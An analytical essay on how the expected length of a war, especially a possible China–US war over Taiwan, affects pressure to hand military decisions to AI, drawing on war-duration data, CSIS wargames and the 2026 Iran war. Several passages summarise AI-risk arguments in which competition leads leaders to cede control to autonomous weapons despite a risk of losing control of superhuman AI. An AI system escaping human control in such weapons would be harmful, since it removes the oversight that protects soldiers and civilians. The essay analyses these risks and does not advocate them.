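# Short wars, long wars and the pressure to delegate military decisions to AI

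## Why would the length of a war affect how much control is given to AI?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Warships have carried guns roughly like this for decades to defend against missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner. AI has since made machines better at harder jobs, such as recognising a type of ship in a camera image or proposing targets to a headquarters. Governments now have to decide which military decisions people will keep. Delegation means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make.

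Many writers on AI risk think governments have little real choice about delegating military decisions to AI, because if one state delegates and fights better for it, its rivals must do the same or risk defeat. This fear of defeat creates delegation pressure, an incentive to delegate too. How strong the pressure is, and whether it acts before a war or during one, depends on how long the war would last. Planners worry most about a war between China and the United States over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. If that war ended in two weeks, both sides would have fought it with their peacetime force, meaning the weapons, software, trained people and rules they had on the first day. If it lasted three years, they would have used up most of that force and would be fighting with whatever they had built since.

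### Who picks the ship

Suppose a soldier on Taiwan's west coast launches a drone that must find and hit a landing ship in the strait.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends back pictures and strikes only after an operator has chosen a ship and approved the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, also puts some "fire and forget" missiles in this category, because a person has identified the target before the missile steers itself there. So if the radio link fails a second after the operator marks a ship, the drone can finish the attack alone and still count as having a human in the loop.

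With a human on the loop, the drone searches, selects a ship and begins its attack by itself, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator, who is watching, calls it off.

Under full autonomy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also calls "human out of the loop", a commander sends the drone to a stretch of water to attack landing ships, and it finds and hits one without anyone approving or supervising the attack. People still choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody looks at the ship before the strike, so nobody would notice if it were a ferry.

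Real weapons don't fit neatly into these categories. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, notes that there is no universally accepted test for a "fully autonomous" weapon and that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. Practice can also differ from the written rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that operators in combat may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests, and that people under such pressure tend to trust the machine. An operator who had to approve a new ship as a target every few seconds would be in the loop mostly in name, so control can pass to machines without any change in the rules.

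### The competitive argument

Stripped down, the argument that rivalry forces delegation goes like this:

1. Delegating some military decisions makes a force fight better.
2. At least one rival will therefore delegate.
3. A state that keeps people in control will lose to that rival, or fall so far behind that it must give way.
4. So control passes to machines, even if every government would have preferred otherwise.

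Several works on AI risk argue that competition creates pressure to give AI more control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that countries relying on humans for defence could be at a significant disadvantage against countries willing to give AI more power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a commander whose adversary has AI-enhanced command and control, and holds that competitors in this position cede control "because they cannot afford not to". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a ratchet, mostly in the economy, in which everyone needs more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace.

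In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect AI to speed up combat until people can no longer assess the battlefield in time and have to cede decisions. They also explain why leaders might knowingly accept this. A leader might estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons and a 99 percent chance of losing the war without them. Since people at war often see the fight as existential, a rational leader could accept the 10 percent risk, even if it meant a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

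The numbers are only illustrative, but suppose that victory is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also, generously, that the state that delegates wins whenever it avoids catastrophe. Delegating is then worth 0.9, and refraining is worth 0.01 plus 0.99 times the value the leader puts on defeat. Delegating is better if the leader values defeat below about 0.9, as almost any leader who minds losing would. If there is a war, and the state has a 99 percent chance of losing it without delegating, the argument for delegating is very strong.

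### Why the argument weakens in peacetime

A state at peace that does not delegate faces the 99 percent chance of defeat only if war comes. Let *q* be the chance that war comes while the weapons are in service, give peace the same value as victory, 1, and assume that the 10 percent risk begins as soon as the weapons are switched on. Delegating is still worth 0.9. Refraining is now worth 1 − 0.99*q*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the value of defeat. Even a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction (*d* = 0) should refrain if *q* is below about one in ten. For a leader who values defeat at 0.5, the threshold is about one in five.

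The opposite is true of systems that can do less damage. The worst failure of a single sea drone is a sunk ferry, so there is almost no risk of catastrophe to weigh against delegation, which looks acceptable even when war is unlikely. The gap in the argument is largest for the systems that are most dangerous to delegate to.

There is also a historical reason to doubt that competition forces much change in peacetime. In *Reinventing Military Innovation*, the strategist Edward Luttwak compares armed forces with firms. A firm that neither innovates nor copies others goes out of business. Similarly, commanders at war can copy an inventive enemy instead of innovating themselves, but those who do neither "rarely escape defeat". Armed forces face no such pressure in peacetime, and can stay inefficient for decades without visible consequences.

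Luttwak's best example concerns drones. In 1982 the Israeli army fought Syrian forces with a mechanised division that had its own unmanned aircraft. In 2012 he found that the major armies had still not made drones a standard part of their ground formations, although small observation drones were cheap and obviously useful for seeing over the next hill. He thinks that in wartime other armies would have copied the Israelis "with desperate urgency". Similarly, the US Navy put no gas turbines in its ships until 1975, long after the British navy and the US Coast Guard had shown that they were reliable. Nina Kollars, who studies military innovation, makes the related point that soldiers at war change their weapons and tactics because the enemy keeps changing, and in peacetime they face no such enemy.

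Luttwak picked cases that suit his argument, in an essay largely about what he sees as the failure of the F-35 fighter, and he concedes at least one large exception, the nuclear-powered submarine. Rosen's *Winning the Next War*, a study of how militaries change, goes further and holds that peacetime innovation usually matters most. But Rosen describes a process of persuasion, in which respected senior officers decide that the security environment has shifted, work out a new theory of how to win, and create promotion paths for officers who practise it. This can produce a lot of change, and rivalry may well be what persuades the officers. It still differs from losing battles to a better-run enemy, because it can fail for a long time without anyone suffering the consequences.

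So in peacetime the pressure to delegate depends on what governments believe. They arm against what they think a rival could do, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an AI race to leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis, and think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. In the short story that Hendrycks and his co-authors use to illustrate their argument, officials take the human out of the loop while still at peace, because a new weapon has made them fear a surprise attack that does decisive damage before they can respond. They would have much less reason to hurry if they expected to survive the first blow and fight on for years.

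### What a longer war allows

A state that begins a war with people approving every attack has the very poor odds implied by the 99 percent figure only if it must fight the whole war that way.

In a short war, one settled within days or a few weeks, a state must fight with the systems and rules it already has. If its drones cannot find ships without an operator, or its rules forbid them to try, that will probably still be true when the war ends. In a long war, one lasting many months or years, the state may be able to see what works, change the rules, write the software and train people to use it. But it may lose if the course of the war becomes irreversible before the new capability reaches the front.

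Even a good peacetime design lacks the corrections that come from use in war, as an old dispute about missile defence shows. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on why AI suits commerce better than combat, recounts his reasons. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through changes made in the field. The armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks. A missile defence system would be used in a single war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, with no chance to fix anything, against an enemy able to change its weapons on the day of the attack.

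A three-week war over Taiwan would leave more time to correct mistakes than 90 minutes would, and engineers can now send out some software fixes overnight. Even so, a state that delegated too little would have no time to add autonomy, and one that delegated badly, say by relying on drones that attack decoys, would have little time to find out why. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also stresses that wars are rare and that AI systems need many examples to learn from. Each month of a long war would supply more examples.

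### Four reasons to delegate, and how a war changes them

Grey and Segerie name three main reasons for giving weapons more autonomy: speed, jammed communications and cost. Hendrycks and his co-authors add a shortage of operators. Neither work traces how these reasons change during a war, so the changes described below are inferences.

People most often cite speed as the reason to give AI control. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. A drone attacking a landing ship could usually wait for an operator's approval because the ship is slow, but the ship's own defences could not wait when the drone was seconds away. Speed probably matters less after the opening exchange of missiles, unless automation on both sides keeps raising the pace, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect.

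When an enemy jams the radio link to a weapon, the operator can neither approve an attack (human in the loop) nor call it off (human on the loop). Human control then depends on someone having chosen the target before the link was lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations with poor or no communications as the expected use of autonomous weapons. Jamming would be heavy from the first day of a great-power war, and the reason to delegate to AI should grow as the war continues and each side learns the other's frequencies and builds more jammers.

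If every remotely controlled drone needs its own trained operator, the number of operators also limits how many drones a military can use, whereas one person on the loop might supervise several. This pressure to delegate grows if factories produce drones faster than schools train operators, and it could ease later if training catches up.

Autonomous weapons could be cheap enough to field in large numbers. The US Replicator programme, for example, set out to field thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the price of traditional aircraft. Cheap weapons become more attractive as a war uses up expensive missiles and governments have to replace them in bulk.

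Of the four pressures, only speed looks strongest at the start of a war, and it is also the one a government most needs to address early. Jamming is serious both early and late. Shortages of operators and money build up over months, so a government can see them coming and respond.

### The length leaders expect and the length they get

People who make rules for drones in peacetime don't know how long the next war will last, so they base the rules on the length they expect. Whether their choice matters then depends on how long the war actually lasts.

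Suppose the leader from the earlier example, who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, puts the chance of war at one in five. If the leader is sure that any war would be short, restraint carries roughly a one in five chance of disaster. That is worse than the 10 percent risk from delegating, so the leader delegates now. Suppose instead that the weapons and the rival are the same, but the leader gives a war only a one in three chance of being short and believes the state could catch up in a long one without lasting harm. The chance that restraint proves fatal drops to about one in fifteen, so the leader should wait.

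A government can be wrong in expecting either a short war or a long one, and wars often last longer than the people who start them expect. A state that delegates to prepare for a short war and then fights a long one has accepted years of accident risk for a head start it may not have needed, though some of that early experience would surely help. A state that keeps its operators in the loop and plans to loosen the rules in the second month cannot recover if it loses in the third week. A cautious government therefore has a reason to prepare for a short war even when it thinks a long one is more likely. If no war comes, any benefit from delegating must have come from deterrence, which is very hard to measure.

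## How long do wars last, and do leaders foresee it?

Many researchers start with the Correlates of War project, a dataset that counts a conflict between states as a war once about 1,000 people have died in battle. It lists 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). In *Durations of wars*, Peter Ellis (2026) found that these wars lasted a median of 139 days, or about four and a half months, and a mean of 408 days.

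The mean is so far above the median because a war can be much longer than the typical one but not much shorter. The shortest on the list is the four-day "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest is the main phase of the Vietnam War, at 3,734 days. Vietnam accounts for almost a tenth of the roughly 38,800 days that all 95 wars lasted in total. Without it the mean would fall to about 373 days, while the median would hardly move. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical war, though the mean matters more to someone who has to pay for every day of fighting.

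About a third of the wars ended within 74 days. Ellis chose that cutoff because the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, had lasted 74 days when he wrote. To estimate how long it might go on, he looked at the past wars that lasted longer than that. Their median total length was 261 days. One in ten of them ended by day 95, and one in ten lasted beyond day 1,752, nearly five years. Based only on past lengths, a government ten weeks into a war should expect about six more months of it.

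Ellis also plotted the length of each war against its starting date and was surprised to find no trend. Wars didn't become shorter as armies acquired railways, aircraft and guided missiles. But the lengths vary so much that a modest trend could easily go unnoticed in 95 wars, and the list ends before drones became common.

### Why other counts disagree

Benjamin Jensen found many more very short wars and many more very long ones. In *How Does It End?* (2022), a short paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he counted wars between states since 1946 using Uppsala Conflict Data Program records. Of these, 26 percent ended in less than 30 days and another 25 percent within a year. The rest lasted more than a decade on average. By contrast, Weisiger found in *Logics of War* (2013) that only 28 percent of the wars in his data lasted more than a year. His median is about four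 months, close to Ellis's.

Definitions probably explain most of the disagreement. The Uppsala programme records a conflict once it kills 25 people in battle in a year, far below the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000. Its data therefore include clashes that stopped after a few days, before many people had died. They also include border disputes for as long as the deaths stay above 25 a year, and Jensen describes the decade-long wars as "sporadic clashes". He does not state which threshold he used, so this explanation is an inference. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. They include the fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria, both of which the Correlates of War project would probably leave out.

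Estimates of how long wars last also depend on when a war is considered over. Abroad Review's *How do wars end*, a literature review, lists 52 wars between states from 1946 to 2023, with 72 endings in total. Fighting resumed within ten years after 18 of those endings. Counting each resumption as a new war gives shorter wars than counting the whole sequence as one.

A war between China and the United States would very likely pass 1,000 deaths within days, so the Correlates of War figures are a closer guide to it than Jensen's count. Jensen's count does show, though, that some clashes stop before they get that far.

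### What makes a war long

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, tried to predict a war's length from facts known on its first day. They used hazard analysis to estimate how each fact raises or lowers the chance that an ongoing war ends in the next month. These facts included each side's strategy, the terrain, the balance of forces, the size and quality of the armies, and the type of government. In the 77 wars they studied, military circumstances mattered more than the type of government.

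In *Time Present and Time Past*, Long reran the model on the same data and explained the reasoning behind it. Evenly matched sides should fight longer because neither can overwhelm the other, and big armies should fight longer because they take longer to use up. The balance of forces, the total number of soldiers and strategy all remained strong predictors, and democracies tended to fight shorter wars. Long then added a better measure of rivalry, which gives more weight to recent and violent disputes, and found that rivals fight longer wars. He suggests that people who have fought an enemy before are harder to satisfy with a compromise.

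On these measures, a war between China and the United States looks likely to be long, since both have very large forces and neither could easily overwhelm the other. But the model's forecasts are rough. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009) corrected errors in the accuracy figures that Bennett and Stam first reported, though the corrected model still did significantly better than a naive guess.

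Bennett and Stam also found that, on average, strategic surprise and mobilization had little effect on how long wars lasted. This weakens the case for relying on a surprise attack to finish a war quickly. Surprise often wins the first battles, as it did for Germany against the Soviet Union and for Japan against the United States in 1941, but both defenders could replace what they had lost. Surprise may well shorten a war against a defender who cannot rebuild or get help, but an average over 77 wars, most of them of other kinds, would not reveal it.

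Bennett and Stam also concluded that wars are "not duration dependent", meaning that a war's having lasted a long time does not by itself make it less likely to end soon. This seems to contradict Ellis's data, in which a war that has reached day 74 has more time ahead of it than a war had on day one. Both can be true if some wars are harder to end than others. If every war had the same fixed chance of ending each day, a median of 139 days would imply a mean of about 200, but the real mean is twice that. A mixture of wars that tend to end quickly and wars that tend to last would produce the higher mean, and many of the quick ones would be over by day 74. A government still at war in the third month therefore has some evidence that its war is of the longer kind.

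### Wars between great powers

Great-power wars have a reputation for being long because people remember the two world wars. Weisiger points out that France and Austria fought for less than three months in 1859, that Prussia beat Austria in under two months in 1866, and that the Soviet Union and Japan fought two border wars, in 1938 and 1939, that are now nearly forgotten. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 also ended within a year. But the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars and the Korean War all lasted longer than a year.

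That makes five of each, if Japan counts as a great power in 1904 and China in 1950. Even if these ten wars were a random sample from a stable pattern, the true share of great-power wars that end within a year could be anywhere from about a fifth to about four-fifths. In none of the ten did both declared sides have nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons on both sides might end a war early by frightening both governments, or might let it continue for years at a level that neither dares to exceed.

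In all five wars that ended within a year, the loser gave up a province, a border claim or some influence but remained a great power. Other wars with limited stakes lasted longer. Russia and Japan fought for a year and a half over Korea and Manchuria, and the only war so far between China and the United States went on for almost three years after Chinese troops entered Korea.

### The short-war illusion

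*How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev, 2004), a study of 104 wars between states, found that the side that starts a war tends to do worse the longer it lasts. It also found that stronger attackers are slower to change their minds about how the war will end.

The military historian Cathal Nolan, who surveyed six centuries of great-power conflict, describes a "short-war illusion", the hope that one decisive blow can spare an attacker a war of attrition that it would probably lose. *The Short-War Illusion* (Curlee, 2026), a former CIA analyst's article on what Beijing could learn from the Iran war, summarises his argument. Nolan finds the illusion most tempting to the powers that would suffer most if they were wrong. This makes sense even if their leaders are not especially foolish. A state that would win a long war can plan for either length, but a state that would lose one has to plan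 for a quick victory or stay at peace, so any war it plans will be a short one, whatever its generals privately believe.

Curlee's historical examples are Germany in both world wars and Japan at Pearl Harbor, and in all of them the gamble failed. Prussia made a similar bet in 1866 and won. To know how often the bet fails, we would have to count everyone who made it, including the winners. Statistics on the length of wars are a rough substitute. About 72 percent of wars ended within a year by Weisiger's figures, and about a quarter ended within a month by Jensen's. It is therefore often reasonable to expect a fairly short war, but usually not to rely on a very short one unless the case is unusual.

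Germany in 1914 is the standard example of the illusion, but historians now disagree about whether Europe's leaders expected a short war. For decades most held that they did. *Imagined War* (2025), in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War, traces how this became the consensus in the 1970s and 1980s, when Lancelot Farrar popularised the phrase "short war illusion", and argues against it. Ferdinand Foch, the French general most associated with attacking at all costs, had written before the war that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. The phrase about the war "being over by Christmas" came into use after the fighting began, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

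The German army was divided over how long a war would last, according to Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until 1906, thought that Germany could defeat France within weeks. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, came to expect a long war and wanted to build up stocks for one. The War Ministry blocked him, assuming that modern economies were too fragile for a long war and that whoever lost the opening battles would therefore give up. Both camps still agreed on a powerful opening offensive, because they expected the war to be terrible and thought it had to end as soon as possible.

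The newer view seems stronger on what the generals believed, at least in Moltke's case, but the older view still describes what Germany had prepared for. Moltke doubted that the war would be short, yet his army did not get more shells as a result, and he did not become more cautious. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* uses newly found documents to argue that German decision-makers knowingly risked war in 1914, partly because some soldiers thought Germany's chances would only get worse. A government may therefore foresee a long war and still enter it with a peacetime force that its ministries built for a short one. Asking what leaders expect is not enough, because budgets and stockpiles may reflect other people's expectations.

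### Five recent wars

Some wars are short. In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenians controlled, and won in 44 days. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for twelve days that June.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the clearest recent case of the short-war illusion. Curlee writes that Russia tried to kill President Zelensky and take Kyiv within days, and that the plan fell apart almost as quickly. By 2026 the war had lasted longer than the First World War (Saradzhyan 2026). Moscow did have some reason to expect a short war. Jensen, writing soon after the invasion, listed Soviet and Russian operations that had lasted seven days (Hungary in 1956), two days (Czechoslovakia in 1968) and 13 days (Georgia in 2008). But these were the wrong precedents for Ukraine, because none of those opponents put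 up a long defence with large supplies from abroad.

The United States and Israel opened their war with Iran before dawn on 28 February 2026 by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military command. According to Curlee, Iran began firing missiles and drones within hours, kept its chain of command and named a successor within days. It also used mines, drones, missiles and small boats to close the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. American aircraft won control of the air at high altitude and sank most of Iran's larger warships, but could not make the strait safe for tankers. The US Navy then blockaded Iran.

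The war has since appeared to end and then resumed. By mid-May there was a ceasefire that neither side fully kept. In June Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026) reported that the war had ended with an agreement. But the 60-day ceasefire signed on 17 June lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). In late August there were no negotiations, and the war was running down American military stocks, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). In November President Trump said he would wait until after 1 January to decide on his next move, according to IBC World News' *Trump delays decision on new Iran strikes*, while Israel pressed him to join new air strikes.

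On 4 December 2026, 279 days after the first attack, the war was still going. CBS News' *Live Updates* for that day describe a stalemate at sea. Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and the US blockade had turned back 163 ships. The shipping-data company Kpler had counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Trump had said earlier that week that he no longer needed an agreement.

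How long this war has lasted depends on what counts as war. Up to the June agreement it lasted 109 days, less than the median. Ellis kept counting through the spring ceasefire because a blockade is an act of war, and by that rule the war has now passed 261 days, the median he gave for wars that reach day 74. One could also argue that it began in June 2025 and paused for eight months. The choice of definition matters for delegation because a months-long blockade puts less pressure on human decisions than an opening exchange of missiles.

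### What the short wars had in common

Weisiger's theory explains part of the difference. He assumes that two governments fight when at least one of them prefers fighting to the terms on offer, and he distinguishes the reasons for that preference. Sometimes the two sides disagree about who is stronger. Battles then settle the disagreement, the side that did worse than it expected lowers its demands, and they make a deal. Leaders may also fight for goals that their own public doesn't share, and the public eventually loses patience.

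Weisiger traces wars that are both long and intense mainly to a third cause, the commitment problem, in which one side doesn't believe that the other would keep any agreement. A state may fear that a rival will grow stronger and demand more later, or may decide that the rival's leaders are aggressive by nature. More battles don't remove that fear, so the state fights on until its enemy can no longer threaten it. In Weisiger's data, the 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths.

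The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan fits the first cause fairly well. India said at the start that its strikes were limited, neither state's survival was at stake, and both governments could tell their publics that they had won. The war in Ukraine fits the last cause, since Kyiv would find it hard to trust any ceasefire that leaves Russia free to rearm and attack again. The 2026 war with Iran probably does too, because Iran's leader died in the first strike and its government has little reason to believe that a settlement would protect his successor.

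Nagorno-Karabakh is harder to fit. The land mattered greatly to the Armenians who lived there, and they had good reason to distrust Azerbaijan, which took the rest of the region in about a day in 2023. The 2020 war was short because Azerbaijan was much stronger and had drones that the defenders could not stop, and because Armenia's ally, Russia, did not send troops to fight. After Azerbaijani forces took Shusha, a town on the heights above the regional capital, Armenia accepted a ceasefire that left it little bargaining power. The settling time, after which the outcome could no longer be reversed, was perhaps six weeks.

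A war can end quickly because the loser can accept defeat or cannot keep fighting. Leaders can judge some of this beforehand, because they know how much they intend to demand and can estimate whether supplies and allies could reach the defender. Stopping early can leave the dispute unsettled, as the June 2025 war did with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel went back to war over it eight months later, alongside the United States.

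The enemy's willingness to continue is much harder to judge, and it decided the length of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Curlee suggests that a nation fighting for survival will endure far more than one fighting a war of choice, which is plausible but hard to check before the first attack. She also cautions against applying Iran's example directly to Taiwan, a small island that can be cut off by sea and that imports about 97 percent of its energy.

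## Could a war over Taiwan be settled in its first weeks?

Past wars may be a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, which is unusual in some ways. Taiwan is an island about 390 km long and, at the nearest point, 130 km from China. Unlike Ukraine, it has no room to retreat and no land borders across which other countries could send weapons. If Chinese troops took the capital before American forces arrived, the United States would have to accept the loss or start a larger war to undo it.

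### Why China would want to finish quickly

China would want to win quickly mainly because the United States might enter the war. In the invasion scenario of *Island Blitz*, an article from the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, Chinese commanders bombard Taiwan on a fixed timetable rather than until the bombing achieves a set result, because each extra day gives the United States more time to intervene. The timetable comes from Chinese military scholars, some of whom say the campaign should ideally last 15 days. The article also cites Ian Easton, an analyst of Chinese military texts, who finds their writers worried that a longer blockade or bombing campaign would make other democracies more likely to join the war.

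A quick war would also do China less damage. Exports equal a fifth of its economic output, and most of the food, fuel and minerals it imports come by sea. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, in a chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), say a full-scale war would be economically ruinous for China unless Taiwan gave in at once. *Rethinking the Threat* (Grazier, Siebens and Rawlins, 2025) adds that many Chinese soldiers have no siblings, so heavy losses could turn the public against the war. These are as much reasons not to attack at all as reasons to hurry. Wright and Vest also think that a government willing to start such a war would already have accepted the economic damage. If so, the American fleet better explains why China would hurry.

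Chinese military writers have a theory of how to win quickly, whose name Western analysts usually translate as "systems destruction warfare". It treats a modern armed force as a system of interdependent parts, such as radars, command posts, communications and supply depots, and holds that an attacker should break the connections between them. An army that cannot see, receive orders or reload may stop functioning while most of its soldiers are still alive. Against Taiwan, this would mean hitting leaders, headquarters, networks and air bases in the first hours, before any troops landed, and probably American satellites and bases as well.

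Taiwan looks vulnerable to this. Its president, ministries and military headquarters are in or near Taipei, so China could hope to kill or isolate the few people who would organise the defence. Almost all its energy arrives by ship. It spends most of its defence budget on large ships and aircraft that China could destroy at the outset, and it is still waiting for about $32 billion of weapons ordered from the United States, according to *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Seth Jones.

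The strongest case for a short war therefore depends more on Taiwanese politics than on the success of a landing. Taiwan's government might surrender within days, before American ships arrived, if it lost its leaders and electricity and saw no sign of help. Iran's government survived a similar attack in 2026, but it ruled a far larger country that nobody was trying to occupy.

### What happened when CSIS simulated an invasion

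The best-known public test of an invasion is the wargame in *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), which was run 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Players commanded the two sides in a war set in 2026, moving squadrons of aircraft, groups of ships and battalions of soldiers. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks. Fixed rules, rather than an umpire's opinion, decided the results of combat. The designers based these rules on published weapons data and history. For example, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could unload troops.

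They played three runs with the assumptions they thought most likely, then changed the assumptions to see which mattered. The table gives average results per run.

| Assumptions | Time simulated | Outcome | US combat aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 14 days | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
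| Favourable to China | 21 days | Mostly stalemate, with three clear Chinese defeats | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Favourable to the defenders | 7 days | Clear Chinese defeats | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 70 days | China takes Taipei | 0 | 0 | 34 |

In every run, the opening bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, and Chinese troops got ashore. But China could land only about 8,000 soldiers on the first day, compared with 90,000 for the Allies at Normandy, and it had 96 large amphibious ships to bring the rest and supply them. American submarines and bombers and Taiwanese shore batteries sank those ships as they unloaded off the beaches. In the runs with the most likely assumptions, China lost about 90 percent of them.

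The troops ashore then had only airdropped supplies, unless they captured a port or an airfield and kept it working for ordinary cargo ships or planes. So in a typical run, Chinese engineers raced to repair docks and runways while American missiles wrecked them again. In two of the three most likely runs, this contest was over within ten days. In the third, Chinese forces captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed, and the Chinese position was untenable by day 21.

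This evidence supports the idea that a war could be settled quickly, but gives little support to the idea of a quick Chinese victory. All the fast results were Chinese defeats. China won when Taiwan fought alone, and although the outcome was never in doubt, it needed ten weeks to reach the presidential palace. China also won in a deliberately extreme scenario that the designers named "Ragnarok", in which Japan stayed neutral and China could shoot down American bombers. In that scenario the United States lost four aircraft carriers and 43 other large warships, and the designers stopped play after about three weeks because the result was clear.

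Grazier and colleagues reach a similar view based on Taiwan's terrain. Mountains cover nearly 60 percent of the island, and the flat land on the side facing China is full of dense cities and walled rice paddies, so an army that got off the beach would still advance slowly. They call this the weakest of their four reasons to doubt an invasion, because leaders willing to accept enough losses can overcome most military obstacles.

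Taiwan did well in the game only when it resisted, American forces joined within days, and those forces could fight from bases in Japan. When the designers delayed American combat by two weeks, China got many more troops ashore before its ships began to sink. A Chinese planner could see this as a reason to keep the United States out for two weeks, through threats, deception or strikes on its bases, rather than as a reason not to invade.

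### What a three-week game cannot show

The war would be shortest if Taiwan surrendered, but the game's designers assumed that it would fight, because they could find no useful way to simulate a decision to surrender. The game can therefore help us judge how a landing might go against a determined defender, but not how determined Taiwan would be after a bombardment.

The results also don't show how likely each outcome is, because the designers chose how often to test each set of assumptions. Most of the runs (18 or 19, as the published counts differ) used assumptions that favoured China. The results also depend on guesses about how weapons would perform. Tests before the Vietnam War suggested that one American air-to-air missile, the AIM-7, would hit 71 percent of the time, but in combat it destroyed its target only 9 percent of the time. In the runs considered most likely, ships' defences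 let through fewer than one in twelve anti-ship missiles. In real attacks since 1967, about 27 percent of the missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves have hit. When the designers made ship defences worse on both sides, the invasion failed faster, because China had far more ships within range.

Cancian and colleagues also left out any capability that a country had neither demonstrated nor made firm plans to field by 2026, and they turned down players' more inventive ideas. This was sensible for a game about 2026, but it means the results can't show how thousands of autonomous drones in the strait would affect either side.

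The most serious gap is that the game ends after three weeks. A full campaign would generally take months, according to the paper, and the heaviest ground fighting would come after the simulated weeks. Many of the runs that favoured China stopped at a stalemate, with its troops holding the south of the island and both sides short of supplies. Ships, aircraft and missiles largely decide the first three weeks, so a game that covers only those weeks will make them look like the whole war.

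Even shorter games have the same problem to a greater degree. Classified Pentagon wargames reportedly give China much better chances, and Cancian and colleagues suggest one reason is that many US–China games cover only the first few days. Taiwan and its partners are weakest then, after the Chinese missiles have landed and before reinforcements arrive. Ending the games at that point may explain some of the belief in a quick Chinese victory. Cancian and colleagues had only public descriptions of the classified games, so this is partly a guess.

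*Lights Out?*, a wargame published by the same three researchers in July 2025, simulates a Chinese blockade of the island. At CSIS's *Report Launch*, Mark Cancian recalled convoy battles of the Second World War, including PQ 17, which lost most of its ships on the way to the Soviet Union. The comparison suggests a slower contest than the landing in the earlier game. A blockade gradually uses up the island's stored supplies, while the defenders escort one convoy after another. It would be an odd choice for a government that wanted the war over in 15 days, although Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel might lead Beijing to hope for a quick surrender.

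### How soon the missiles would run out

The 2023 game also suggested that both sides would use up their best missiles very early. In every run, the United States fired its entire global stock of roughly 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles within the first week. This assumes that every missile could reach the Pacific and that none were needed for another crisis. Aircraft can launch these missiles from 600 km away, out of reach of Chinese air defences. Taiwan also ran out of anti-ship cruise missiles after about a week, according to CSIS. In the runs that ended in stalemate, China had fired all its ground-launched conventional ballistic missiles and had a third of its long-range cruise missiles left.

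China lost quickly in large part because of a second American missile, the JASSM-ER, a long-range weapon for attacking targets on land. The United States had thousands of them, and in the most likely runs the designers assumed that the missile could also hit moving ships, though this is unclear from public sources. In the runs that favoured China, the designers assumed that it could not, and the Chinese landing fleet survived longer, in some runs for a month.

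*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a 2026 CSIS study by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, estimates that in the first 39 days of the war with Iran the United States fired more than 1,100 JASSMs and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. It also used between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, more than half of its stock, according to CSIS estimates reported by Fox News. Exact stocks are secret, and these figures come from budget documents and reported use.

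Most of the money to replace these missiles is available, but production is slow. Cancian and Park expect the JASSM stock to recover within months to a year, because the Air Force had been ordering nearly 500 annually and many were already on the way. Stocks of two naval interceptors, the SM-3 and SM-6, would return to pre-war levels by early 2029. THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles, would take until the end of 2029, and Tomahawk until late 2030. These dates are probably too early, because fighting resumed after the June ceasefire.

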